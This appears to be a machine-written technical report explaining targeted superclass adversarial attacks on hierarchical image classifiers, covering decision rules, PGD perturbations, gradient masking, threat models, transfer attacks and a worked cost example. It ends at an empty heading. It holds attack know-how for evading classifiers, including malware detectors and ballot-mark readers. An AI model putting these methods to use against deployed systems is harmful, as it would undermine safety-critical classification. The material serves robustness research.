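# Targeted superclass attacks on hierarchical image classifiers

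## How hierarchical image classifiers decide, and how small changes fool them

A hierarchical image classifier assigns each picture a specific class, such as "Persian cat", and a broader class that contains it, such as "cat". The broader class helps distinguish minor errors from serious ones. *Superclass Adversarial Attack* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters a Persian cat. Mistaking the cat for a Siamese has little effect because the broader class is still correct, but if the classifier mistakes it for a 120 km/h minimum-speed sign, the car may cause an accident.

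An attacker can cause both kinds of error. The neural networks behind modern image classifiers react strongly to certain tiny changes in a picture that a person would barely notice. A superclass attack uses these changes to make the broad answer wrong. In the targeted form, the attacker chooses in advance which wrong superclass the classifier should give, such as "vehicle", and accepts any specific class inside it, such as sedan or minivan.

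### Labels, superclasses and scores

A label is the most specific class a classifier can output, which some papers call a fine label or fine class. A superclass, or coarse class, is a named group of labels. The superclass map $T$ sends each label to its superclass, and $S_c$ is the set of labels in superclass $c$. For example, $T$ sends "Persian cat" to "cat", and $S_{\text{cat}}$ contains "Persian cat", "Siamese cat" and "tabby cat".

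People choose the map in different ways. The builders of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took their classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019, *Making Better Mistakes*). Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, also use WordNet for ImageNet, but for datasets without a ready hierarchy they ask ChatGPT for superclasses and check the result by hand. Kumano and colleagues raise the possibility of a map that groups things by how dangerous they are. Some maps suit a network better than others. When Bertinetto and colleagues shuffled a hierarchy at random and trained networks on it, the mistakes were much farther from the true label on the shuffled tree. Networks tend to confuse things that look alike, and a map that ignores appearance puts those things in different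 superclasses.

Many hierarchies have more than two levels, though work on superclass attacks mostly uses only two. For deeper trees, Bertinetto and colleagues grade a mistake by how far up the tree the branches of the true and predicted labels meet. Over the years, the well-known ImageNet networks made far fewer mistakes, but by this measure the remaining ones were about as severe as before. The organisers of the ImageNet competition had stopped using their own hierarchical measure in 2012 because it ranked the entries in the same order as plain error rates.

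To choose a label, a classifier computes a score $g_i(x)$ for every label $i$ of the picture $x$, and the largest score wins. In a neural network the raw scores are called logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $l_i$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(l_i)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j)}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It keeps the order of the scores, so the label with the highest logit also has the highest probability. The probabilities are only the network's estimates, and on an attacked picture they can be high for a plainly wrong label.

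### How a small change fools the network

An adversarial example is an image $x + \delta$ that looks almost the same as the original $x$ but that the network misclassifies. The added part, $\delta$, is the perturbation. Superclass attacks that use such images are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained network without changing the network itself. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data.

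Researchers usually define "small" with a norm, a measure of the size of $\delta$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest norm that the attacker may use. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) use an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. The $\ell_\infty$ budget lets every value change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values, so the $\ell_2$ budget allows an even change of roughly 2.3/255 in all of them, or a change of 0.5 in one value and none in the rest. Both norms stand in for what a person would notice, which is much harder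 to measure.

The standard way to search inside a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the input gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a score or a loss changes as the pixels change, so the attacker needs some access to the network. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, which grows as the probability of label $y$ falls. If $y$ is the true label, one PGD step under an $\ell_\infty$ budget is

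$$x_{j+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big[x_j + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(x_j, y))\big]$$

Here the gradient determines only whether each pixel value goes up or down, and every value moves by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then pulls back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original. To reach a chosen label, the attacker replaces $y$ with that label and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss and so raises the label's probability. Kumano and colleagues take up to 100 steps with $\alpha = 2/255$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$. Four steps in the same direction move a pixel value from its starting point to the $\epsilon$ limit, and the attacker uses the remaining steps to find a better combination of changes.

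Ma and colleagues trained an unprotected network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels. It correctly labelled 73.21% of the unaltered test pictures, but only 0.01% of those altered by 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

Adversarial training is the best-known remedy. During training, an inner search looks for the perturbation that hurts the network most, and an outer search adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to withstand it:

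$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the training pictures, and PGD does the inner search. With this training, the CIFAR-100 network of Ma and colleagues got 21.36% of the attacked pictures right, but its accuracy on unaltered ones dropped to 58.62%. The attack used in training also matters. Dong and colleagues tested three earlier training methods for CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to text. All three had trained the model against attacks on labels, and its accuracy was poor when the attack aimed at superclasses.

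### Four rules for choosing the superclass

Choosing a superclass from label probabilities requires a rule. The simplest is the top-label rule, which finds the label with the largest probability and looks up its superclass, $T(\arg\max_i p_i)$. Bottom-up classifiers use this rule. It only needs an ordinary network and the map $T$ from labels to superclasses, so anyone can turn an existing classifier into a hierarchical one.

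The summing rule adds up the probabilities of all the labels in each superclass and picks the superclass with the largest total, $\arg\max_c \sum_{i \in S_c} p_i$. Ma and colleagues give an example with four labels at 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first two labels form one superclass and the last two another, the totals are 0.6 and 0.4, so the rule picks the first superclass. The top-label rule gives the same answer here, because the most probable label, at 0.4, is also in the first superclass.

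In a top-down, or coarse-to-fine, classifier, a separate superclass classifier first picks the superclass, and a second stage then picks a label within it. Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) attack classifiers of this design in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*.

The multiplication rule also uses separate estimates for the two levels, but it commits to nothing until it has combined them. The probability of a label is the probability of its superclass times the probability of the label within that superclass:

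$$P(\text{label}) = P(\text{superclass}) \times P(\text{label} \mid \text{superclass})$$

The classifier takes the label with the largest product and looks up its superclass. Ma and colleagues built such a system for CIFAR-100 out of 21 networks. One scores the 20 superclasses, and each of the others scores the labels within one superclass. *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification* (Jain, Karthik and Gandhi, 2023) describes a related method that uses coarse predictions to correct the label predictions of a trained network. The correction made mistakes less severe and raised label accuracy on two large datasets.

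### When the rules disagree

Suppose a network classifies a picture of a Persian cat and assigns a probability of 0.4 to "Persian cat" and 0.2 each to "sedan", "minivan" and "taxi". The top-label rule gives the correct superclass, "cat", because "Persian cat" is the most probable label. The summing rule gives "vehicle", because the three vehicle probabilities add up to 0.6.

The two designs with a separate superclass classifier can also give different answers. Suppose that classifier assigns 0.6 to "cat" and 0.4 to "vehicle", and the highest label probability is 0.4 within "cat" and 0.9 within "vehicle". A top-down classifier chooses "cat" because it picks the superclass first. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.24 for the best cat label and 0.36 for the best vehicle label, so the multiplication rule selects "vehicle".

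The top-label and summing rules must agree when one label has a probability above 0.5, because its superclass then has more than half of the total. They can disagree only when the network is uncertain enough that no label has a probability above 0.5. Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) show the effect of uncertainty with blurred photographs in *To Each Metric Its Decoding*. They applied three decision rules to the probabilities of a single network, and the answers differed more as the blur increased.

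A minimal attack also leaves the classifier uncertain. Under the top-label rule, the smallest change that moves a picture out of "cat" ends just past the point where a cat label and a label outside "cat" tie for first place. Two tied labels cannot both have a probability above 0.5, so the guarantee for labels above 0.5 does not apply there. An attacker allowed a larger change can continue until the new label has a probability of 0.9, and then both rules give the wrong superclass.

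Whether an attack succeeds depends on the rule. With the cat at 0.4 and three vehicles at 0.2 each, an attacker who wanted "vehicle" has failed against a top-label classifier but succeeded against a summing one. If one vehicle has 0.4 and three kinds of cat have 0.2 each, the results are reversed. The rule also affects which labels the attacker should raise. Against the top-label rule, the attacker only needs to raise a single outside label above all the others, and Kumano and colleagues see no advantage in raising several. Against the summing rule, small gains across many labels of one superclass all count toward its total. Kumano and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both judge success by the top label, so their figures for superclass accuracy, the share of pictures whose predicted superclass is correct, could be different under another rule, even for the same attacked pictures.

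If the probabilities are accurate, the better rule depends on which error one wants to avoid. Choosing superclass $c$ is wrong with probability $1 - \sum_{i \in S_c} p_i$, so the summing rule makes the fewest superclass errors, while the top label makes the fewest label errors. Plaud and colleagues work out the best rule for many other ways of measuring mistakes, and note that in practice people often take the top label whichever measure they use. This reasoning doesn't hold under attack, because an attack is designed to make the probabilities inaccurate.

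Most of the evidence on unattacked pictures favors summing an ordinary network's class probabilities over using a separate superclass classifier. Valmadre (2022), in *Hierarchical classification at multiple operating points*, compared an ordinary network with summed probabilities against top-down designs, on ImageNet and on a set of 10,000 species. The ordinary network was more accurate at every trade-off between specific and safe answers. Valmadre's explanation is that a broad class can be so varied that a network learns it better as a union of specific ones. The top-down designs did relatively well only on classes absent from training. Ma and colleagues found more mixed results. Their 21-network system chose the right superclass for 81.24% of unaltered CIFAR-100 pictures, against 82.57% for a single network, but on a subset with 25 labels the multi-network design was more accurate, at 94.36%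 against 92.68%.

### The datasets

Five collections of labelled pictures recur in this field.

| Dataset | Pictures | Labels | Superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Grey images of clothing, 28 by 28 pixels | 10 | 5 in one grouping: tops, bottoms, shoes, dresses, other |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs | 10 | 2: animals and vehicles |
| CIFAR-100 | Small colour photographs | 100 | 20, with five labels each |
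| ImageNet | Photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 | 558 in the grouping of Kumano and colleagues |
| iNaturalist-H | Photographs of living things | 1,010 species | A biological tree, from 72 genera up to 3 kingdoms |

*A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021) introduced the last of these as a large, long-tailed test of robustness, in which some species have many pictures and a great many species have few.

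The datasets group their labels so differently that their superclass results are hard to compare. In CIFAR-10, mistaking a bird for a horse is not a superclass error, since both are animals. CIFAR-100 splits vehicles into two superclasses, with buses in one and streetcars in the other, so confusing those two does count as an error. The ImageNet grouping averages only 1.79 labels per superclass, so an attack that ignores superclasses will often move the prediction out of the true superclass by chance.

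## What the attacker is assumed to know

Most work on superclass attacks assumes a white-box attacker, who can compute the score $g_i(x)$ of every label $i$ and its input gradient $\nabla_x g_i(x)$ for any picture $x$. The attacker also knows the superclass map $T$ and, once the classifier is in use, may add a perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ to the picture. A method that needs only this access works on any classifier that provides it, whether or not the classifier is a neural network.

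Suppose a classifier gives a picture logits of 6 for "Persian cat", 4 for "sedan" and 3 for "minivan", and the attacker wants "vehicle". The scores show how far each label is from winning: the sedan is 2 behind and the minivan 3. The gradients show which pixels to change. After a small change $\delta$, label $j$ has gained on the cat label $i$ by about

$$\delta^\top\big(\nabla_x g_j(x) - \nabla_x g_i(x)\big)$$

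Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the largest possible gain per unit of change is the length of the vector in brackets. If that length is 2 for the sedan and 6 for the minivan, the sedan's score needs a change of size 1 to match the cat's, while the minivan's needs only 0.5, even though it starts lower. The attacker knows from the map that either vehicle counts as success. These estimates hold only while the gradients stay roughly constant, so many attacks recompute them after every step.

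### Where the assumption comes from

The threat model has its roots in research on spam and malware filters. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked classifiers with two classes, malicious and legitimate, and a single differentiable score $g(x)$ that is positive for malicious samples. Starting from a malicious sample $x_0$, their attacker looks for

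$$x^* = \arg\min_x\; \hat g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max}$$

Here $d$ measures the change and $d_{\max}$ is the budget. An attacker with perfect knowledge uses the real score, so $\hat g = g$. An attacker with limited knowledge knows only the type of classifier and the features it uses. This attacker has to train a substitute on other samples, ideally labelled by querying the real classifier, and uses the substitute's score as $\hat g$. Both attackers push the score as low as the budget allows, because the defender could easily stop a sample that only just crossed the boundary by shifting the threshold a little.

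The main test used classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Adding five to ten got nearly every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Attacks using substitute classifiers trained on only 100 files, a fifth as many as in the original training set, worked almost as well as attacks with perfect knowledge.

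Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, but for a reason that gave little comfort. Gradient descent only finds its way downhill from where it stands, so it can stop in a local minimum or on a flat stretch where the gradient is close to zero. The networks' scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, and for most malicious files the search stalled after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards resemblance to $n$ known legitimate samples $x_i$:

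$$F(x) = \hat g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

The function $k$ is large when $x$ is close to $x_i$, $h$ sets how close $x$ must be, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the term. With this term, the attack evaded the networks far more often. On linear classifiers, the term led the attack along a less direct path, and it succeeded less often.

When a classifier has more than two classes, a picture can become less like a cat without becoming more like a vehicle. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, showed that descent on the winning score can lower the two highest scores together and never change their order. A targeted attack therefore has to compare the current class's score with the desired one's. Han and Rubinstein used gradient descent on the ratio of the two, because on the support vector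 machines they studied even the difference could shrink without changing sign. Attacks on neural networks mostly use the difference, computed from logits.

### Why logits are safer than probabilities

Part of the flatness that stopped the early attack comes from the last step of the network. The networks of Biggio and colleagues squeezed their output into the range from 0 to 1, which multiplies the gradient by $g(1-g)$. That factor is almost zero whenever the network is confident. Softmax has the same effect. If $y_i$ is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit $l_i$ is

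$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial l_i} = p_i - y_i$$

When the network gives the true label a probability very close to 1, these differences are all close to 0 and give an attacker almost no information about how to raise the loss.

Rounding can turn a very small gradient into exactly zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) documents this in undefended networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one filled-in mark, the two logits were about 49.2 and −48.6. The smaller probability should have been around $3 \times 10^{-43}$, but the computer rounded it to 0, and the gradient was zero at every pixel. One network, a ResNet-20, had a zero gradient at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles tested. Another ResNet-20, trained on a harder set that included marginal marks, still classified 64.4% of bubbles correctly when a cross-entropy attack could change every pixel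 by any amount. An attack on the difference between the logits reduced its accuracy to 0 with a budget of only 4/255.

The problem is less severe when the attack targets a label $t$, because the gradient with respect to $l_t$ is then $p_t - 1$, which is close to −1 when the network assigns $t$ a low probability. But software that rounds $p_t$ to 0 before taking its logarithm still fails.

A defence called defensive distillation owed its apparent success to this weakness. It trains a network in a way that makes the inputs to softmax much larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank those inputs again, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and reached the chosen label for 96.4% of pictures of handwritten digits. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by the same two researchers, compared seven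 objectives for targeted attacks. The most effective used logits:

$$\max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} l_i - l_t,\; 0\Big)$$

The target's logit gap to the top-scoring class stays informative however confident the network is. Logits are also enough under the summing rule. All the probabilities share the same denominator, so the superclass with the largest total probability also has the largest $\sum_{i \in S_c} \exp(l_i)$.

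### When gradients mislead

Vanishing probabilities are one case of gradient masking, in which a classifier's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist near the input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference as robust to white-box attackers. Seven relied on masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Some of the seven used operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

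Some steps in hierarchical classifiers have no useful derivative. In a bottom-up classifier, the output of the superclass lookup changes only when the top label changes. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attacker has to work with the scores that go into the lookup. The problem is worse in a top-down classifier that commits to one branch. Once it has chosen "cat", the label scores come from a network that only tells cats apart. Their gradients can be used to turn a Persian into a Siamese, but not to reach "vehicle". An evaluation that used only those gradients would make the superclass look very secure. The attacker also needs the gradients of the superclass stage, which attacks on such classifiers use.

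In Athalye and colleagues' general method for handling hard steps, the attacker runs the real classifier forwards but replaces the hard step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a hard choice of branch, a natural approximation is to weight every branch by its superclass probability. *Divided We Fall* (2025) tests a related design, in which a gating network blends the answers of nine classifiers. Its attacks differentiate through the gate and all nine classifiers so that the routing doesn't mask the gradient.

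Warning signs of masking include one-step attacks doing better than repeated ones, black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones, random search succeeding where gradients fail, and a larger budget failing to help. One of the ballot networks showed the last sign. Under the cross-entropy attack, its accuracy was 0% with a budget of 64/255 but 45.3% with a budget of 255/255, even though the larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does.

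The absence of the five warning signs is weaker evidence, because some masked defences don't show them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) therefore object to treating the signs as a sufficient test in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Researchers commonly respond by running AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many defences looked much weaker under it. The problem remains open, as *Auto-ART* (2026) finds no single procedure that deals with masking in every kind of system. Although a successful white-box attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, a failed attack may only mean that the attacker followed a bad gradient.

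### Taking the access away

The map from labels to superclasses is the easiest item to do without. If a classifier outputs both a label and a superclass, each output reveals one entry of the map, and an attacker can rebuild most of it by classifying ordinary pictures. If the map stays hidden, the attacker can guess it from WordNet or common sense and aim at a label that almost certainly belongs to the target superclass, such as "sedan" for "vehicle". This requires a larger perturbation whenever a label that less clearly belongs would have been closer. Guessing is riskier when the groupings are unusual, as with the two vehicle superclasses in CIFAR-100.

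An attacker who sees scores but no gradients can estimate the gradients by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the scores change. For a CIFAR picture, a single gradient takes 3,073 queries, and 100 steps of PGD would take more than 300,000. Practical score-based attacks use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once in random patterns.

Some services return only the top answer. The attacker can then start from a picture of a car, which the classifier places in "vehicle", and gradually move it towards the cat picture, checking at each step that the answer is still "vehicle". If the service reports the superclass, this works without the map from labels to superclasses, and the starting picture can come from any label in the target superclass.

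These attacks are slow, and a defence can make them slower. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that, against a defended malware detector, a score-based attack succeeded 24.3% of the time with an average of 2,847 queries, and a label-only attack succeeded 18.7% of the time with an average of 1,923. Gradient attacks succeeded 31.2% to 37.2% of the time. Image classifiers may behave differently, but a service can easily notice or limit thousands of queries per picture.

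### Transfer from another model

An attacker with no access to the victim network can craft the picture on a different network and hope that it also fools the victim. This is called a transfer attack, and reaching a chosen label this way is much harder than causing any error. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested 25 methods for targeted transfer on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures with a budget of 16/255. Pictures crafted on a ResNet-50 with L2T, one of the strongest methods, reached the chosen label on that network every time. They succeeded 80.5% of the time on VGG-16, an older design, and 41.5% on a vision transformer, which processes images quite differently. Against a network with adversarial training, they succeeded 0.2% of the time. OPS was the only method to exceed 0.3% against that network, with a success rate of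 45.2%.

For a superclass attacker these rates are minimums, since a picture classified under another label of the same superclass also counts as a success. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) transfers pictures from one ResNet-50 to five other networks. Its success rate isn't such a minimum, because it counts a success whenever the target is among the victim's five most probable labels, even if the top label belongs to another superclass.

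Most transfer tests also give the attacker a substitute trained on the same data and labels as the victim. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) removed this advantage in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*. They built 30 superclasses, each from five ImageNet classes, and split them into two sets of 15. They trained the attacker's two networks on one set and six victim networks on the other, so the attacker had no network trained on the target class.

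The attacker first queries the victim model with ordinary pictures from the attacker's own classes and records its top predictions. If the model classifies many lizards as "snake", "lizard" can serve as a proxy for "snake". The attacker then perturbs a picture towards the proxy, within a budget of 16/255. One version of the attack raises the proxy's probability at the output of the attacker's networks. The other makes the picture resemble the proxy in the networks' intermediate layers, which represent features such as texture and shape. The table gives the share of pictures that reached the target, averaged over the six victims.

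| Target in the victim | Proxy in the attacker's networks | Output attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two dog classes | Spaniels | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicles | Small vehicles | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Snakes | Lizards | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Big cats | House cats | 11.3% | 54.1% |
| Beetles | Insects | 8.1% | 32.0% |
| Large vehicles | Boats | 1.1% | 2.1% |

The dog result, which had the highest rate in the test, comes closest to a targeted superclass attack as defined here. Inkawhich and colleagues accepted either terriers or retrievers, reasoning that the attacker wanted the concept of a dog. In the bottom row, the perturbations hardly ever transferred even though the victim models often classified boats as large vehicles, so a good match between classes isn't enough. Success also depended on the starting picture. Attacks aimed at "snake" succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures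 and 32% of clothing pictures.

In a second split, where the two sets had less in common, the best pair used trains as the proxy for large vehicles and succeeded 44.8% of the time. With monkeys as the proxy for mustelids, the family that includes weasels and otters, adding 1,000 queries raised the feature attack's success rate from 24% to 81%. Queries without the transferred starting point succeeded 30% of the time.

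This attacker still needs the victim's top predictions to find proxies, although the best matches were obvious enough to guess. The results also suggest that broad categories are well suited to transfer attacks. Networks trained on different animals and vehicles seem to learn some of the same features, and *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) similarly describes targeted noise as adding features of the target class.

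Transfer to specific labels on unfamiliar data is much weaker. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) argues that earlier work on this problem leaked information, because the attackers used networks trained on the supposedly unknown data. Its method trains only on ImageNet and takes an example picture of the target. It succeeded 5% to 21% of the time against classifiers of bird species, aircraft and cars, where two earlier methods stayed below 2%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, its best result was 13.1%, barely better than the average of about 10% for an attack that ignored the target.

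### How strong an attacker to assume

The white-box assumption covers the worst case because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. A defence that survives the best possible white-box attack is therefore safe from weaker attackers with the same budget. If a defence has been tested only against weak attackers, it may fail as soon as someone obtains the weights.

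The objection to assuming full access is that few real attackers have the weights of a private classifier, and the transfer results show how much this matters. A white-box success rate near 100% is little evidence of what an outsider with a few hundred queries could do. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) regards black-box attacks as the suitable test for real services, but notes that they generally come with no guarantee of success. Arguments for full access can also be weak. The ballot researchers justify the assumption by citing a voting-system requirement that vendors describe how their machines classify marks, but such a description would reveal much less than a copy of the weights.

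The white-box assumption is often realistic for bottom-up image classifiers, because an attacker can download the same published network and WordNet grouping that the builder used. In those cases, the white-box results reflect the actual risk. For a private classifier with a query limit, they are better treated as an upper bound, and a fair estimate of the risk also requires testing a transfer attack and using a realistic number of queries.

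## Leaving a superclass and entering a chosen one

Attacks on a hierarchical image classifier differ in which wrong labels count as success. Given a picture of a Persian cat, an attacker who only wants to change the label succeeds with "Siamese cat". An attacker who wants to leave the true superclass needs a label outside it, such as "stop sign". In a targeted superclass attack, the label must fall within one chosen superclass, such as "vehicle", but can be any label in it. The narrowest goal is to produce one given label, such as "sedan".

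### The four goals as conditions on the scores

The conditions are simplest for a bottom-up classifier, which predicts the superclass of its highest-scoring label. Let $y$ be the label of the unaltered picture and $a = T(y)$ its superclass, and assume that the classifier gets both right. The chosen superclass $c$ differs from $a$, and $t$ is one of the labels in $c$. The table gives the scores for the altered picture $x + \delta$.

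| Goal | Condition on the scores |
|---|---|
| Change the label | $\max_{i \ne y} g_i > g_y$ |
| Leave the true superclass $a$ | $\max_{j \notin S_a} g_j > \max_{i \in S_a} g_i$ |
| Enter the chosen superclass $c$ | $\max_{j \in S_c} g_j > \max_{i \notin S_c} g_i$ |
| Reach the given label $t$ in $c$ | $g_t > \max_{i \ne t} g_i$ |

An image leaves the superclass "cat" only when some label outside it scores higher than every cat label. If that label scores higher than "Persian cat" alone, the classifier may still predict another kind of cat.

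An attack moves an image into "vehicle" when at least one vehicle label scores higher than every label outside "vehicle", including signs and dogs as well as cats. That label doesn't have to score higher than the other vehicle labels. If "sedan" scores higher than every outside label but lower than "minivan", the classifier predicts "minivan" and the attack still succeeds.

Published definitions of leaving a superclass differ on how to treat pictures that the classifier gets wrong before the attack. Ma and colleagues count a hierarchical adversarial example only if the classifier labelled the original correctly. Kumano and colleagues set no such condition, so a picture that starts in the wrong superclass counts as a success without any perturbation. Their undefended network put 12.5% of unaltered CIFAR-100 pictures in the wrong superclass.

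### Why the narrower goals cost at least as much

Let the cost $d$ of a goal be the size of the smallest perturbation that achieves it. Strictly speaking, this is a limit, because at exactly that size two scores only tie. The four costs always come in the same order:

$$d_{\text{change}} \;\le\; d_{\text{leave}} \;\le\; d_{\text{enter}}(c) \;\le\; d_{\text{reach}}(t)$$

The proof shows that any perturbation that achieves a narrower goal also achieves the wider ones. If $\delta$ makes $t$ the top label, the lookup returns $c$, because $t$ belongs to $c$. If the lookup returns $c$, the top label is outside $a$, because no label belongs to both $a$ and $c$. If the top label is outside $a$, it is no longer $y$, because $y$ belongs to $a$. The smallest perturbation that achieves a wider goal therefore can't be larger than the smallest one that achieves a narrower goal.

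Alkhouri, Atia and Mikhael proved the inequality between changing the label and leaving the superclass in Proposition 1 of their work on hierarchical classifiers. This report extends their argument to a chosen superclass and a given label to obtain the other two inequalities.

The argument works for any norm and any way of computing the scores, even if every altered pixel value has to stay within the valid range. If no perturbation can achieve a goal, the required perturbation size counts as infinite. But the argument depends on the top-label rule. Under the summing rule, the most probable label can lie outside the winning superclass, so reaching a label doesn't guarantee entering its superclass.

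Neighbouring goals in the ordering can require perturbations of the same size. For a single picture, changing the label and reaching a specified label require the same minimum perturbation whenever the specified label is the nearest one. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) call the second goal "strictly harder" in *Guessing Smart*, which is slightly too strong for a single picture. The ordering also applies to the smallest possible perturbations, not necessarily to those a real search finds. A search can find a small perturbation for a narrow goal and miss an even smaller one for a wide goal, so measured sizes may not follow the ordering.

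A proof that no perturbation within the budget can move a picture out of "cat" also proves that none can move it into another superclass, but a proof that none can move it into "vehicle" doesn't rule out "stop sign". Leino and Fredrikson (2021) similarly note in *Relaxing Local Robustness* that resisting a targeted attack on labels takes a weaker guarantee than resisting every change of label. Experiments on real networks are needed to find out how much larger a perturbation must be to enter a chosen superclass than to leave the original one, and whether that difference makes hierarchical classifiers safer.

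### The nearest label sets the cost

A picture enters $c$ exactly when one of the labels in $c$ wins, and it leaves $a$ exactly when it enters some other superclass. This gives two formulas:

$$d_{\text{enter}}(c) = \min_{j \in S_c} d_{\text{reach}}(j), \qquad d_{\text{leave}} = \min_{c' \ne a} d_{\text{enter}}(c')$$

A perturbation moves an image into superclass $c$ exactly when it moves the image to one of the labels in $c$, so the smallest such perturbation leads to the nearest label in $c$. Combining the formulas shows that the smallest perturbation that leaves the true superclass leads to the nearest label outside it.

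Alkhouri, Bak and colleagues use this fact in a proof in *On the Coarse Robustness of Classifiers*, where they try every outside label as a target and keep the smallest perturbation. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, describes the same approach for flat attacks, in which running several targeted attacks and keeping the smallest result gives an untargeted attack. Practical algorithms usually try only some of the labels.

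An attacker who aims at label $j$ to enter $c$ can also drop the requirement that $j$ beat the other labels in $c$. The smallest perturbation needed for $j$ may then shrink, but never below $d_{\text{enter}}(c)$, because any perturbation that meets the looser condition still puts the picture in $c$. The minimum over the labels in $c$ is therefore the same with or without the requirement.

### An example with five labels

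This example uses a picture with only two pixel values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which start at 0 and can become positive or negative. The classifier has five labels in three superclasses. The last column gives the distance from the starting point at which each label ties with the current top label.

| Label | Superclass | Score | Score at the start | Cost of reaching the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | Cats | $0$ | 0 | Already the answer |
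| Siamese | Cats | $x_1 - 1$ | −1 | 1 |
| Sedan | Vehicles | $2x_1 - 4$ | −4 | 3 |
| Truck | Vehicles | $x_2 - 2.5$ | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stop sign | Signs | $-2x_2 - 3.6$ | −3.6 | 1.8 |

The smallest change that alters the label raises $x_1$ to 1, where the Siamese and Persian scores are equal, but the image stays in the cat superclass. Leaving that superclass takes a change of 1.8, which reaches the nearest outside label, stop sign. Entering the vehicle superclass takes a change of 2.5, which reaches truck. Reaching sedan specifically takes a change of 3. These four sizes are the same under the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms because each of these smallest changes alters only one of the two pixel values.

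The size of the perturbation needed to reach sedan shows why a label has to score higher than every label in the true superclass. The next table lists the three relevant scores as $x_1$ rises and $x_2$ stays at 0.

| $x_1$ | Persian | Siamese | Sedan | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 | Persian |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | Siamese |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Siamese |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | Siamese |
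| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Siamese and sedan tie |
| 3.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | Sedan |

Sedan's score passes Persian's at $x_1 = 2$ but passes Siamese's only at $x_1 = 3$. An attacker who compared sedan only with the original label, Persian, would stop just after $x_1 = 2$, where the classifier predicts Siamese. The delay comes from the gradients. Sedan starts 4 behind Persian and gains 2 on it per unit of $x_1$, so it needs 2 units to catch up. It starts only 3 behind Siamese, but increasing $x_1$ also raises Siamese's score, so sedan gains only 1 per unit and needs 3 units.

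Stop sign starts with a lower score than truck, but its score rises more steeply, so a smaller change to the picture reaches it. That change also lowers truck's score from −2.5 to −4.3, which works against an attacker who wants a vehicle. The smallest change that takes a picture out of its superclass can therefore move it further from the superclass the attacker wants.

### Minimum and average costs

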